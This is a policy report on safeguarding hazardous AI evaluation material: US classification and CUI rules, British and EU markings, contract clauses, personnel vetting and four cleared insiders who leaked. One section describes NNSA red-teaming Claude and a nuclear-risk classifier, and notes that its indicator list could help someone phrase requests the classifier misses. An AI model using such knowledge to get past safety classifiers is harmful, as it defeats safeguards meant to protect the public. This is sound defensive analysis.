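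The information must also be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. An answer key that a supplier writes for NIST would meet this condition, so officials could classify it if it were dangerous enough. Under the order, a contractor who writes something and believes it should be classified has to protect it as if it were and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

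Officials have good reasons to avoid classifying evaluation items. Every reader would need a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, and the supplier would need approved buildings and computers. Evaluators also couldn't send a classified question to an ordinary commercial AI model, because the company's servers and staff aren't approved to receive it. The American centre does unclassified evaluations, which avoids these problems but leaves its suppliers' most hazardous rubrics without the strongest legal protection.

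Some nuclear information is classified from its creation, without anyone having to mark it. Congress created this category, called Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and gave it its present definition in the 1954 Act. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material and the use of that material to produce energy. The government's position is that such information is classified even when it is produced by a private person who has never seen a secret document.

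The government tested that position in 1979, when it obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. The author, Howard Morland, had no clearance and worked from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the US Constitution allows such a ban.

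A physicist writing evaluation items could therefore create Restricted Data by accident, on a laptop not approved for it. A supplier's contract for nuclear items should exclude weapon design. It should also name an official whom authors must call if they think they have strayed into weapon design, and prohibit them from emailing the text while they wait.

### Sharing indicators in place of classified content

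The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, has given an AI company some of its expertise without handing over secrets. It began working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency then gave the company a list of indicators that help to tell worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level at which it could share it with Anthropic's staff.

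Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations automatically. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its release on 21 August 2025. NNSA couldn't share its classified material and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples that NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

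The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8% divided by 5.2%). If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is so few that the true false alarm rate could still be almost 4%. Anthropic did find false alarms in real use, when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons for ordinary reasons.

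Anthropic was a partner here, but an agency could use the same method with a paid supplier. Annotators could use a list of indicators to sort model responses, and officials with clearances could then grade the worrying ones. The list couldn't replace an answer key, because a grader can recognise that a response concerns weapons without knowing whether its instructions would work.

The list also needs protection because it shows what experts look for, and someone could use it to phrase requests that the classifier would miss. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards. If it shares the list too, each new recipient has to accept the same limits on passing it on.

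### Controlled unclassified information

Below the classified levels, the main American marking is Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). Even if a document seems dangerous, an official can apply the marking only when a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits the agency to protect that kind of information. The National Archives keeps a register of the categories that qualify.

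Export-controlled technical data is a category of controlled unclassified information (CUI), so the export review of an evaluation item can also determine how the item is marked. An unpublished rubric on producing a listed pathogen would probably qualify as CUI if a supplier wrote it for an agency. An item on how an attacker might avoid capture may not fit any CUI category.

Another category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, covers what chemical plants told the Department of Homeland Security about their weak points and security plans, under a programme whose legal authority Congress allowed to expire in July 2023. Despite its name, it doesn't cover questions about making or handling a chemical. It could matter if the author of a threat model had used a plant's confidential security assessment.

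Contractors that hold CUI on their own computers generally must follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements on subjects such as access control and record-keeping. The Pentagon has applied it to defence contractors since 2017, and Revision 2, the version now in force for them, has 110 requirements.

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors meet their cybersecurity requirements. Since November 2025, contractors have had to assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, many would also have needed a certificate from an outside assessor, but the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) suspended this second phase on 13 July, according to its *About CMMC* page. Contractors must still assess themselves and protect the information.

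The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, explained in a memo that the certificates cost too much, there were too few assessors, and small firms were giving up on defence work. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes.

CMMC doesn't bind a supplier that works only for NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. But a government that wanted certificates from evaluation suppliers would face the same difficulty, perhaps a worse one, since some of the best biosecurity experts work for small nonprofits. Self-assessment costs much less and has some legal force, because a contractor that lies about its security to win federal money can face a claim under the False Claims Act.

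### The proposed rule for all US agencies

Civilian agencies have had no common contract clause for CUI, and some have written their own guidance. JD Supra's *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems* describes the guidance from the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government. The FAR Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, proposed a common clause in January 2025 and a revised one on 23 June 2026. The revision is part of a rewrite of the whole rulebook, set out in the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). Comments closed on 23 July, and the council gave no date for a final rule.

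Under the proposal, the agency would fill in a standard form for each contract expected to involve CUI. According to law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), the agency would use the form to identify the information, state whether it will be held in a government-controlled facility, and set out the contractor's marking duties. The form would become part of the contract, so a supplier could see its duties in one place.

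The contractor's systems would have to meet Revision 3 of the NIST catalogue, and any cloud service handling CUI would need security equivalent to the government's "Moderate" standard for cloud providers. Agencies could also require an outside assessor to check compliance, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026).

The proposed rule would cover commercial services, so it could apply to AI evaluations such as NIST's chemical and biological work, which NIST described as commercial and bought through simplified procedures. NIST's public notice contains no security terms, but these would more naturally appear in the statement of work, which NIST amended during the competition. If the rule becomes final and a future task order involves CUI, the contract would have to include the new clause.

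All of this would still depend on the agency recognising CUI. DefenseScoop reported that contractors have told the Pentagon its CUI markings are "inconsistent" and have caused "operational friction". Under the proposal, a contractor that believes it has found unmarked CUI would have to report it within 72 hours and protect it until an official decides.

That duty is hard to apply to evaluation items. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education, asked the council what objective signs count as "clear evidence" that a document is unmarked CUI. A freelance translator almost certainly wouldn't find such evidence in a rubric, though an experienced export lawyer might.

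### British and European markings

The United Kingdom has three classification levels: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. OFFICIAL covers nearly all routine government work, including work by contractors. Officials add the SENSITIVE marking to OFFICIAL information that they don't intend to release and that would interest hostile people, activists or the media. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a warning within the lowest level. Staff are supposed to add instructions about who may see the document and how to send it.

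British criminal law can also apply to a contractor who discloses unmarked information. Under section 4 of the Official Secrets Act 1989, a government contractor commits an offence by disclosing information from their government work without authority, if the disclosure results in a crime or would be likely to. Leaking an answer key might be an offence, but prosecutors would have to show that a crime was likely, which would be difficult for most single items.

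The European Union has four classification levels, from RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED to TRÈS SECRET UE/EU TOP SECRET. Below these, the European Commission recognises "sensitive non-classified" information, which it must protect because of a legal duty or the information's sensitivity. The Commission's security rules limit access to this information to people who need to know it, and allow a marking with handling instructions where necessary.

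The AI Act also requires everyone involved in applying it to protect the confidentiality of information they obtain in that work, particularly about trade secrets, investigations, and matters of public and national security. This duty probably binds the consortium that tests CBRN risks for the AI Office. It is less clear whether the duty covers test questions written by the consortium's own staff, because these may not count as information the consortium "obtained".

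The European Commission wants its new evaluation tools kept private, but its tender notice doesn't attach a marking to them or state how a contractor should store them. The consortium members and their three subcontractors need those details in their contracts.

### Items that earn no marking

Suppose a scientist uses published papers to write a rubric about an organism that is on no export list. The rubric would be useful to an attacker because of how it ranks the published methods. The table shows how the three systems might treat the rubric.

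| System | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US classification | None, unless an official decides to classify it | Officials could cite weapons of mass destruction, but the work would then need cleared people and systems |
| US Restricted Data | None | The subject is biological |
| US CUI | Possibly none | It may fit no category in the register |
| UK | OFFICIAL, probably with the SENSITIVE marking | Officials can judge how much it would interest a hostile person |
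| EU | Sensitive non-classified, if an official marks it | Officials can act on its sensitivity alone |

The gap is therefore widest in the United States, where the unclassified marking depends on a legal category. British and European officials have more freedom to base a marking on what someone could do with the document, but their markings still create duties for a supplier only through a contract.

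An unmarked American rubric still has some protection. It would count as Federal Contract Information, a broad term for information "not intended for public release" that someone provides to or produces for the government under a contract. A standard clause sets 15 basic security requirements for systems that hold this information, such as limiting access to authorised users, guarding against malicious software and wiping storage devices before disposal. The clause does not require suppliers to encrypt the files, report a leak or check the background of anyone who reads them. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* notes that the 2026 rewrite would renumber this clause and the one for classified work, so suppliers that copy old subcontract templates would need to update them.

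A contract with no specific restriction on publication may allow it. The usual American data-rights clause, where included, lets the supplier use, release and publish data it first produces under the contract, unless a law or another term forbids it. A stricter standard clause requires the government's written permission to release or publish such data. If an agency chose the first clause by habit, and the rubric was unmarked and outside export law, the supplier could lawfully publish it.

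### A British order form in practice

A published British contract, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025), shows how far ordinary terms cover handling duties. The UK science department (DSIT) drew up the order with RAND Europe, a research organisation, on 5 December 2025 for a study of AI in critical national infrastructure such as energy and water. The work was for the AI Security Institute, had a budget of up to £350,000 and ran for six months from January 2026.

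The study is a fair test for two reasons, although it has nothing to do with CBRN weapons. RAND had to write "fragility profiles" of the energy and water sectors, and these profiles could interest an attacker. The institute has also bought evaluations of AI models under the same purchasing agreement, RM6200, including a £5 million contract for cyber and autonomous capabilities that DSIT announced in *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

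The order covers personal data in the most detail. Each side must tell the other within 48 hours of learning of a breach or of circumstances likely to cause one. DSIT can inspect RAND's procedures and premises, as well as the premises of third parties that help with the work. Staff who see personal data need training, outside processors must accept equivalent duties, and several paragraphs set out who pays if a regulator imposes a fine.

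The terms for everything else are much shorter. RAND must have "appropriate arrangements for data security at all times" and describe its technical measures. For the buyer's security policy, DSIT links to the government's general collection of security guidance. It also incorporates a standard security schedule, but the published form shows only the attached file's name.

Standard schedules from other British agreements suggest what such a file usually contains. Crown Commercial Service's *Order Schedule 9 (Security)* (2020) defines a "Breach of Security" to include the loss or unauthorised disclosure of any information or data used in connection with the contract, which would cover a leaked answer key. Another version of Crown Commercial Service's *Order Schedule 9 (Security)* requires the supplier to follow a security management plan. The supplier writes this plan, and the quality of protection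 depends heavily on it.

The order's specification requires RAND to have measures for managing subcontractors and to choose them in an "open and transparent manner". DSIT lists no key subcontractors. The order also incorporates a schedule on "supply chain visibility", which in its usual form is about fair access to government business. It requires the supplier to advertise larger subcontracts publicly and report how much it spends with small firms. This could be harmful for hazardous items, because it would tell outsiders which small firm holds the material.

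DSIT included no term specifically about hazardous information in the order. The form's section for special terms, which would override the standard ones, is blank. Leaking a dangerous document would still breach a general duty of confidentiality. But the order has no rules for RAND on who may read such a document, which tools may process it, or what to do in the first hour after a leak.

British officials could easily write handling duties into a contract. Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 9A (Security)* guidance for a newer agreement says buyers may write their own security requirements into an order or choose one of two model schedules. A third model, Sell2Wales' *Schedule 16 (Security) (Short Form)* (2025), has tick-boxes for duties such as keeping data in secure premises, reporting breaches promptly and returning or deleting data on request.

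### Clauses for hazardous items

The table compares the terms a CBRN evaluation contract would need with those DSIT wrote into the RAND order itself, excluding the attached standard schedules.

| Clause | What hazardous items need | What the RAND order has |
|---|---|---|
| Need to know | A list of the people who may open each tier, which only an official can extend | Named contacts and key staff, but no list of readers |
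| Subcontractors | Written approval before any firm or freelancer sees an item | A duty to manage them and choose them openly |
| AI tools | A ban on any tool the government hasn't approved | Nothing |
| Incident notice | A call within hours, even if the supplier only suspects a leak | 48 hours, for personal data |
| Audit | Inspection of every system and workplace that holds items | Inspection for personal data, and access to the data behind RAND's findings |
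| Ownership | Government ownership of items, drafts and translations, with no reuse for other clients | DSIT owns the intellectual property in everything delivered |
| Publication | Approval before any release, including talks and examples in sales material | DSIT decides what to publish, and RAND prepares redacted and full versions |
| Return and destruction | Deletion at every tier, with written confirmation | Erasure of personal data, and a short exit plan |
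| Liability | A cap high enough to make security worth paying for | A standard cap in the core terms |

DSIT's publication clause is the best of these and would suit evaluation work with little change. Its quality clause would need more thought, because it requires RAND to have everything it delivers independently checked, perhaps by an outside academic. In a CBRN project, that academic would be one more person reading hazardous content, so the official should approve the person by name.

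**Subcontractors.** British government contracts commonly require the buyer's consent for a "key" subcontractor. A firm counts as key if it delivers a whole package of work, plays a role the buyer considers critical or receives more than 10% of the contract's value. Deloitte expected to subcontract about 9% of its chemical and biological evaluation contract, just under the 10% threshold. A freelance translator would receive far less but read every rubric. For hazardous items, the need for consent should depend on what a subcontractor will see.

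Flow-down can also fail through neglect. Suppose each organisation in the chain passes on the full terms 90% of the time. If the terms go from the government to a prime contractor, then to a translation agency, then to a freelancer, the probability that the freelancer receives them in full is 0.9³, or about 73%. The 90% is an assumed figure, but the calculation shows why long chains are risky even when most firms are careful.

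The proposed US rule would require the contractor to copy the CUI clause into each relevant subcontract almost word for word. Subcontractors would also report incidents directly to the government, whereas under the 2025 version they would have told only the firm above them. A firm that can't comply because of another country's law would have to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours. This could affect a translation agency in Seoul, which must also obey Korean law.

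Alternatively, each freelancer could sign a confidentiality agreement directly with the government. This takes more paperwork, but officials would no longer depend on two private firms to enforce the terms.

A ban on AI tools has to cover more than chatbots. Word processors, email programs and translation software now often include AI features that send text to an outside company, sometimes without the user choosing it. A clause that forbids all "AI tools" will either stop people working or lead them to ignore it. A short list of permitted software is clearer, and the supplier can switch off everything else on the computers it provides. The proposed cloud standard would already exclude many consumer services for CUI, but unmarked items need the ban in the contract.

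**Incident notice.** The 48-hour deadline in the RAND order and the 72-hour deadline in the US proposal suit incidents whose main harm develops slowly. If a rubric appears on a public website, officials need to know the same day, because they may be able to have it taken down before many people copy it. The US drafters lengthened their deadline from eight hours to 72, partly to get more accurate first reports. A contract could get both speed and accuracy by requiring an immediate call with whatever the supplier knows, then a written report within three days.

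The 2026 proposal's definition of an incident leaves out "suspected" incidents and mishandling that doesn't lead to disclosure, unauthorised access, or improper changes or destruction. Under that definition, a translator who saved a rubric on her own laptop might have nothing to report unless someone else opened it. An evaluation contract should require her to report the mistake anyway, because officials could still remove the file safely. It should also avoid punishing prompt and honest reports too harshly, or people will hide their mistakes.

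**Return and destruction.** Deleting items is usually straightforward, but a CUI incident can delay it. The proposed US rule would require the contractor to keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after an incident so that investigators can examine them. Those copies may contain every item the system held. The contract should say that investigation takes priority over deletion and that the copies must be kept in storage as secure as the original.

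The exit plan requirement in the RAND order shows a more ordinary problem with standard terms. DSIT asks for a plan of no more than two pages under "Schedule 9 (Exit Management)", but the order lists Schedule 9 as security and Schedule 10 as exit management. Any sensible reader would understand what DSIT meant, but a supplier holding an answer key shouldn't have to guess which schedule covers when to delete the file.

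The RAND order uses the liability cap in the core terms of the purchasing agreement. Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2020), which belong to a different agreement, set the general cap at the greater of £1 million and 150% of the year's estimated charges. Under those terms, the cap would be £1 million for a £350,000 contract and £1.425 million for a year's work worth £950,000. The same terms allow up to £10 million a year for claims under their data protection indemnity.

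No liability cap would compensate for an attack, and unlimited liability would probably drive away the small specialist firms that governments need. A cap should be judged by whether the supplier would lose more from a leak than it saves by neglecting security. A £1 million cap may be enough to deter a nonprofit with a small budget, but a large consulting firm could absorb the loss. The June 2026 US proposal no longer specifies a contractor's liability for CUI incidents, so a contractor mainly risks losing the contract, being banned from future work and facing a fraud claim if it lied about its security.

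## Vetting people: clearances, lighter checks and cleared insiders who leaked

Before giving a translator an answer key, officials vet her to judge whether she will follow her contract's rules on using it. They check who she is, what she has done and who might be able to pressure her. The most thorough form of vetting is a security clearance, which governments designed for classified information. Most evaluation items aren't classified, so officials have to decide whether to put contractors through the clearance process anyway, use lighter checks, or look for people who already hold clearances from other work.

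### How an American contractor gets cleared

Neither a firm nor a person can apply for a clearance on their own. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for contractors that do classified work, requires a firm to have a sponsor, either a government agency or an already cleared contractor, and to need classified information for a government purpose. Officials then decide whether to grant a facility clearance, which covers the whole organisation. The firm must be organised under American law, located in the United States and free of foreign control that officials consider too risky. Its top manager, its security officer and the person who runs its insider threat programme must also be cleared.

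A prime contractor needs a facility clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will see classified material. An agency therefore can't hire an uncleared consulting firm and have it pass the classified part to a cleared translation agency.

Next, the individual employee fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check it against records and interview people where necessary, and a government agency decides whether the person is eligible. Top Secret requires a deeper investigation than Secret. The Energy Department has its own eligibility procedure for nuclear weapons data.

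To read classified information, a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government, and their employer must establish that they need the particular information for their task (the "need to know" requirement).

Some of these rules fit evaluation work badly. Contractors must keep clearance requests to a minimum and may not use them to build up "a cache of cleared employees", so a supplier with an as-needed agreement, like the ones NIST signed in 2025, couldn't have twenty linguists cleared in case an order arrived. Freelance consultants can see classified material only on the hiring firm's premises or on authorised visits, but many freelance translators work from home.

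Officials used to recheck most cleared people only when a reinvestigation came due years later. In the early 2020s they largely replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which software regularly checks official records and alerts security staff to anything worrying. This creates a lot of work. The backlog of alerts needing further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform.

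About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. Their employers complain that nobody can tell them how long an alert will take to resolve, and some of the employees flagged are still working in trusted posts. Record checks are good at finding arrests and unpaid debts but much less likely to reveal a new romance or growing anger at the government.

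### Non-citizens with a rare language

Non-citizens can't hold an American clearance. In rare cases, a contractor can get a non-citizen a *limited access authorization* if the person has unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. Someone who knows chemistry and is fluent in a little-studied language might qualify.

The authorization covers less than a clearance does. It goes no higher than Secret, covers one project and ends when the project does, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most American vetting. It is also no quicker to get, since the person undergoes the same tier of investigation as someone seeking Top Secret access and a senior government official has to endorse the application. The authorization doesn't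 replace the nationality rules in export law, so before applying, the contractor needs either a written decision that the information may be disclosed or an export licence from the State Department.

The exclusions matter more for CBRN work. A limited access authorization never covers nuclear Restricted Data, intelligence information, or anything that officials haven't approved for release to the person's own country. A South Korean translator might be allowed to see some chemical or biological material, but an Iranian or Chinese citizen almost certainly wouldn't, and a government may particularly want to test a model in Farsi or Chinese. The practical source of translators for those languages is therefore naturalised American citizens, who can apply for an ordinary clearance.

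### How long Americans wait

ClearanceJobs reported the latest official averages for contractor staff in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

In DCSA's figures, the decision now takes longer than the investigation, mostly because DCSA changed which cases it counts. It used to report only the fastest 90% and now reports all of them, so these figures can't be compared with older ones. But the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that initial Top Secret cases took longer each year from fiscal 2022 to 2025.

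The Performance Accountability Council still used the older method for its investigation figures, which were 60 days for the Top Secret tier and 40 for the Secret tier. According to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), the council's end-to-end averages also mix contractors with large numbers of military recruits, so they are a poor guide to how long a contractor's employee will wait.

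The gap between the two methods gives a rough idea of the slow cases. If the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations average 60 days and all of them average 97, the slowest tenth must average

(97 − 0.9 × 60) ÷ 0.1 = 430 days.

This is only an estimate, because the 97-day figure covers only contractors and the 60-day figure covers everyone. Still, translators probably fall into the slow group more often than engineers do. Many have lived abroad or have family there, which gives investigators more to check, often in countries that won't help.

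Across the government, about 80% of workers start after a preliminary decision, before their full investigation is finished, though the council bases that figure on incomplete reporting from agencies. For classified work, officials can grant temporary eligibility for up to a year, but only to citizens and only if nothing adverse has turned up.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain has more levels, and the one required depends on the post as well as on the classification of the documents. According to the official guidance *National security vetting*, all government contractors with access to government assets need at least the Baseline Personnel Security Standard. For this, the employer checks the person's identity, right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions (those recent or serious enough that the person must still disclose them). The standard isn't formally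 a clearance, but it's enough for access to OFFICIAL information, the classification most evaluation items would have.

The Security Check is for people who need regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material. It adds a security questionnaire, a credit check, a check for older convictions and a search of Security Service (MI5) files. Developed Vetting, for regular access to TOP SECRET material, adds a full review of the person's finances, a long interview with them and interviews with their referees.

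The Counter Terrorist Check, which sits between the baseline and the Security Check, may suit CBRN evaluations best. Officials use it for jobs near public figures or at certain sensitive sites, and for posts that "give access to information or material assessed to be of value to terrorists". An evaluation's answer key for a step where attackers usually fail seems to fit that description, whatever its classification marking. The check covers MI5's records and all convictions, but not finances.

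Recent British waiting times are hard to establish. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the agency fell far short of its targets in 2022. UK Security Vetting aimed to complete 85% of Counter Terrorist Checks and Security Checks within 25 days, but completed 15% on time in September. For Developed Vetting, it aimed to complete 85% within 95 days, but completed 7% on time in April. By November, these figures had risen to 36% and 54% respectively.

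The government reports that the vetting service has fully recovered. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, a minister said the service was meeting all its targets. But when another member asked in April 2026 for the longest waits, the same minister replied in the Cabinet Office's *Defence* (2026) that releasing detailed figures could harm national security. If the old targets still apply, most Security Checks now take less than 25 days, but outsiders can't confirm that.

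Australia is more open about how long clearances take. Its vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), publishes median times, which on 26 November 2026 were 21 working days for the lowest level, 70 for the next and 184 for the highest. All three had risen since the previous financial year, when the highest level took 116. Despite the longer waits, project managers can use these figures to plan.

A British vetting result is also only advice. The department that wants the person decides and carries the risk, as the Cabinet Office's *Public Appointments* (2026) makes clear. In April 2026, the Prime Minister asked Sir Adrian Fulford to review Developed Vetting, including cases where departments had overridden the vetting service. For a translator on an AI Security Institute contract, the science department would have to decide whether to accept a doubtful result, under pressure to avoid delaying the project.

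The European Union leaves clearance investigations to member states, so there is no single European waiting time. Anyone who needs information at CONFIDENTIEL UE/EU CONFIDENTIAL or above must have a clearance from their national authority, and a firm that holds such material needs a facility clearance. For the lowest level, RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED, a security briefing and a need to know are enough. Staff of an American organisation in the Commission's CBRN consortium, such as SecureBio, would probably have to rely on US clearances.

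### Lighter checks

The United States has a faster check for people who handle dangerous organisms. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required scientists to pass a *security risk assessment* before they could work with pathogens and toxins on an official list. The scientist sends in a form and fingerprints, and the FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases.

Federal law bars some people outright, including those convicted of serious crimes, unlawful drug users, and citizens of countries the government lists as sponsors of terrorism who are not permanent residents. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also judge whether the person is suitable and keep watching for problems.

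This model is attractive for evaluation work because the criteria are short and mostly factual, foreign scientists can pass, and nobody has to interview the applicant's neighbours. But a supplier of test questions can't just request a check, because the scheme serves laboratories and other organisations that are registered to hold the agents. It also covers only access to the organisms, so a scientist doesn't need FBI approval to write a rubric about working with them.

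The assessment also covers less than a clearance does. A person with heavy debts, a grudge or a close friend in a foreign intelligence service could pass it.

American agencies can also use "public trust" vetting, which is for posts whose holders could damage confidence in the government without harming national security. Many contractors already go through it, and agencies expect to have everyone in such posts under continuous vetting by the end of 2027. It is probably the closest American equivalent to the British baseline, with the advantage that agencies can use it for unclassified work.

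Commercial annotation firms do less vetting. They commonly ask a freelancer to photograph an identity document and take a selfie, and software compares the faces. Some will buy a criminal record search if the client pays for it. Together, these checks confirm that a real person opened the account and has no conviction in the records the search company could reach. If the person has lived in several countries, the company may be able to reach few of the relevant records.

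Freelancers also lend and sell verified accounts, so the person who reads the item may not be the one in the photograph. Repeating the face check at each login helps, but it doesn't stop someone from looking over the translator's shoulder at home.

### A translator with twenty hours of work

If a supplier hired a Farsi translator for twenty hours, she would get through between 20 and 120 tasks at the pace of Scale AI's Korean project. Even in a job this small, she would read enough to do serious damage if the items were the most hazardous in the set.

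| Check | Main things it covers | Wait | Fit for this job |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Secret clearance | Records, foreign ties, finances, interviews where needed | 197 days on average | Too slow, and available only for classified work |
| UK Counter Terrorist Check | MI5 records, all convictions | 25-day target in 2022 | Good for the worst items |
| UK baseline standard | Identity, right to work, job history, unspent convictions | No official figure | Good for most items |
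| US pathogen risk assessment | FBI databases | No published target for translators | Right depth, but she isn't eligible |
| Annotation firm's check | Identity, sometimes convictions | Minutes to days | Enough only for harmless items |

For a translator working on items in the Limited tier, a sensible minimum is the British baseline check or its equivalent, a direct question about who else she works for, and a confidentiality agreement with the government itself. This would take days or weeks. Requiring a full clearance would add months and would probably lead the supplier to use whichever translator was available, who might be worse at Farsi or chemistry.

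Closed items justify looking for someone who already holds a clearance. Moving such a person between jobs is quick. The Performance Accountability Council put the time for accepting an existing clearance within the Department of War at up to two days. But cleared bilingual experts are hard to find, because bilingual experts are scarce even without a clearance requirement.

If no cleared person is available, supervision can make up for some of the missing investigation. British rules already let a person who has passed only the baseline check see SECRET material under supervision, in exceptional cases and with written permission. A Farsi translator could do her twenty hours of work in the supplier's office, on its computer, with someone from the project in the room. That would take half a week of a supervisor's time, which is a much smaller burden than a six-month wait.

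### Four cleared people

Even the most thorough vetting can fail. Each person in the table worked for a contractor or on contract and held a top-level clearance when they removed the material.

| | Role | What left | How it left | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamai Leibowitz, 2009 | FBI contract linguist | Five Secret documents on communications intelligence | Passed to a blogger | The blogger published some of it; the FBI hasn't said how it identified the source | 20 months in prison |
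| Mariam Thompson, 2019–20 | Military contract linguist in Iraq | Names of informants and other secrets | Passed to a man linked to Hezbollah | Logs showed unusual searches | 23 years in prison |
| Reality Winner, 2017 | Linguist for an NSA contractor | One Top Secret report | Printed and posted to a news outlet | Print logs and email records | 63 months in prison |
| Los Alamos worker, 2006 | Subcontract employee scanning an archive | Nuclear weapons documents | Paper copies and a portable drive | Police found them at her home by chance | Probation |

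**Shamai Leibowitz** worked in an FBI office in Maryland from January to August 2009. That April, he gave five documents to the host of a public blog (Department of Justice, *Former FBI Contract Linguist Sentenced for Leaking Classified Information to Blogger*). The judge who sentenced him didn't know what the documents contained, but they later turned out to include transcripts of wiretapped conversations at the Israeli embassy (The World, *New details revealed in secret leaking case*, 2013).

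At his sentencing, Leibowitz said he had seen what he took to be violations of the law and had reported them to his superiors, "who did nothing about them", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded. He had reason to present himself well, but if his account is true, having someone credible outside his office to complain to might have prevented the leak. An annotator on an AI contract could be in a similar position, for example if she believed that a company was releasing a dangerous model and officials were ignoring the test results.

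**Mariam Thompson** held a Top Secret clearance at an American base overseas (Department of Justice's *Defense Department Linguist Pleads Guilty*). She passed information to a man she had fallen in love with and hoped would marry her, knowing it would help Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group (Stars and Stripes' *Pentagon linguist sentenced to 23 years for exposing US sources in Iraq* (2021)). According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Department Linguist Charged With Espionage*, the information included informants' true names.

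Investigators noticed that from the end of December 2019 the linguist had been opening dozens of files on human sources that she had no need to see. When they searched her quarters in February, they found a handwritten note in Arabic under her mattress with details from classified files. Disabling a copy function cannot prevent this kind of leak, because a linguist has to understand a text well to do her job and can then take the important part with her in her memory or on a scrap of paper.

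**Reality Winner** had been an Air Force linguist before she joined Pluribus International, a contractor at a National Security Agency site in Georgia, in February 2017. That May she printed a report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to *The Intercept*, a news website. A journalist showed a copy to the government to verify it. Officials saw creases in the pages, which suggested that someone had printed the original and carried it out. The agency checked its logs and found that six people had printed the report. Of those six, only Winner had exchanged emails with *The Intercept* from her work computer, about an unrelated matter.

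The investigation took only days because few people had printed the document and the system had recorded each of them. On a project where thirty people can open every item and nobody keeps a log, investigators might never identify the source of a similar leak.

**The Los Alamos worker** was in her early twenties and worked for a firm that was digitising the nuclear laboratory's paper archive. She held a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret. In October 2006, local police who came to her home on another matter found classified pages and a portable drive holding more. She said she had taken the documents home to catch up on work, and investigators found no evidence that she had passed them to anyone. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

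The department's inspector general put much of the blame on the laboratory, where staff had left open computer ports that anyone could use to copy secret files. The department later proposed a $3 million penalty against the University of California, the laboratory's former operator.

Of the four cases, hers most resembles evaluation work. She was a junior employee of a small subcontractor, doing clerical work on weapons documents, with a backlog to clear. Many people on an annotation contract fit that description. Background checks aren't designed to flag conscientious people who are behind schedule, because they screen for disloyalty and vulnerability to blackmail.

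Tighter access would have helped in some of these cases but not others. Thompson and Winner took material that their jobs didn't require, which they could do only because the system let them open it. Leibowitz had lawful access to the kind of documents he leaked, and the Los Alamos worker was supposed to be scanning the documents she took. For people whose work requires the material, limiting how much they have at one time matters more than limiting what else they can open.

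### What four leaks can't prove

These four cases don't show that vetting fails, because they include only leaks that came to light. Three were discovered because someone published the material, searched carelessly or had a chance encounter with the police. Nobody knows how many cleared people have leaked without being noticed, and a careful spy would be the least likely to appear in a court record.

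There is also no count of people who held a clearance for a whole career and never leaked, though they are surely the great majority. Even with that count, a researcher couldn't measure what vetting achieves without comparing cleared people with uncleared people who had the same access, and governments don't create that second group. The cases leave out everyone whom vetting turned away, some of whom might have leaked.

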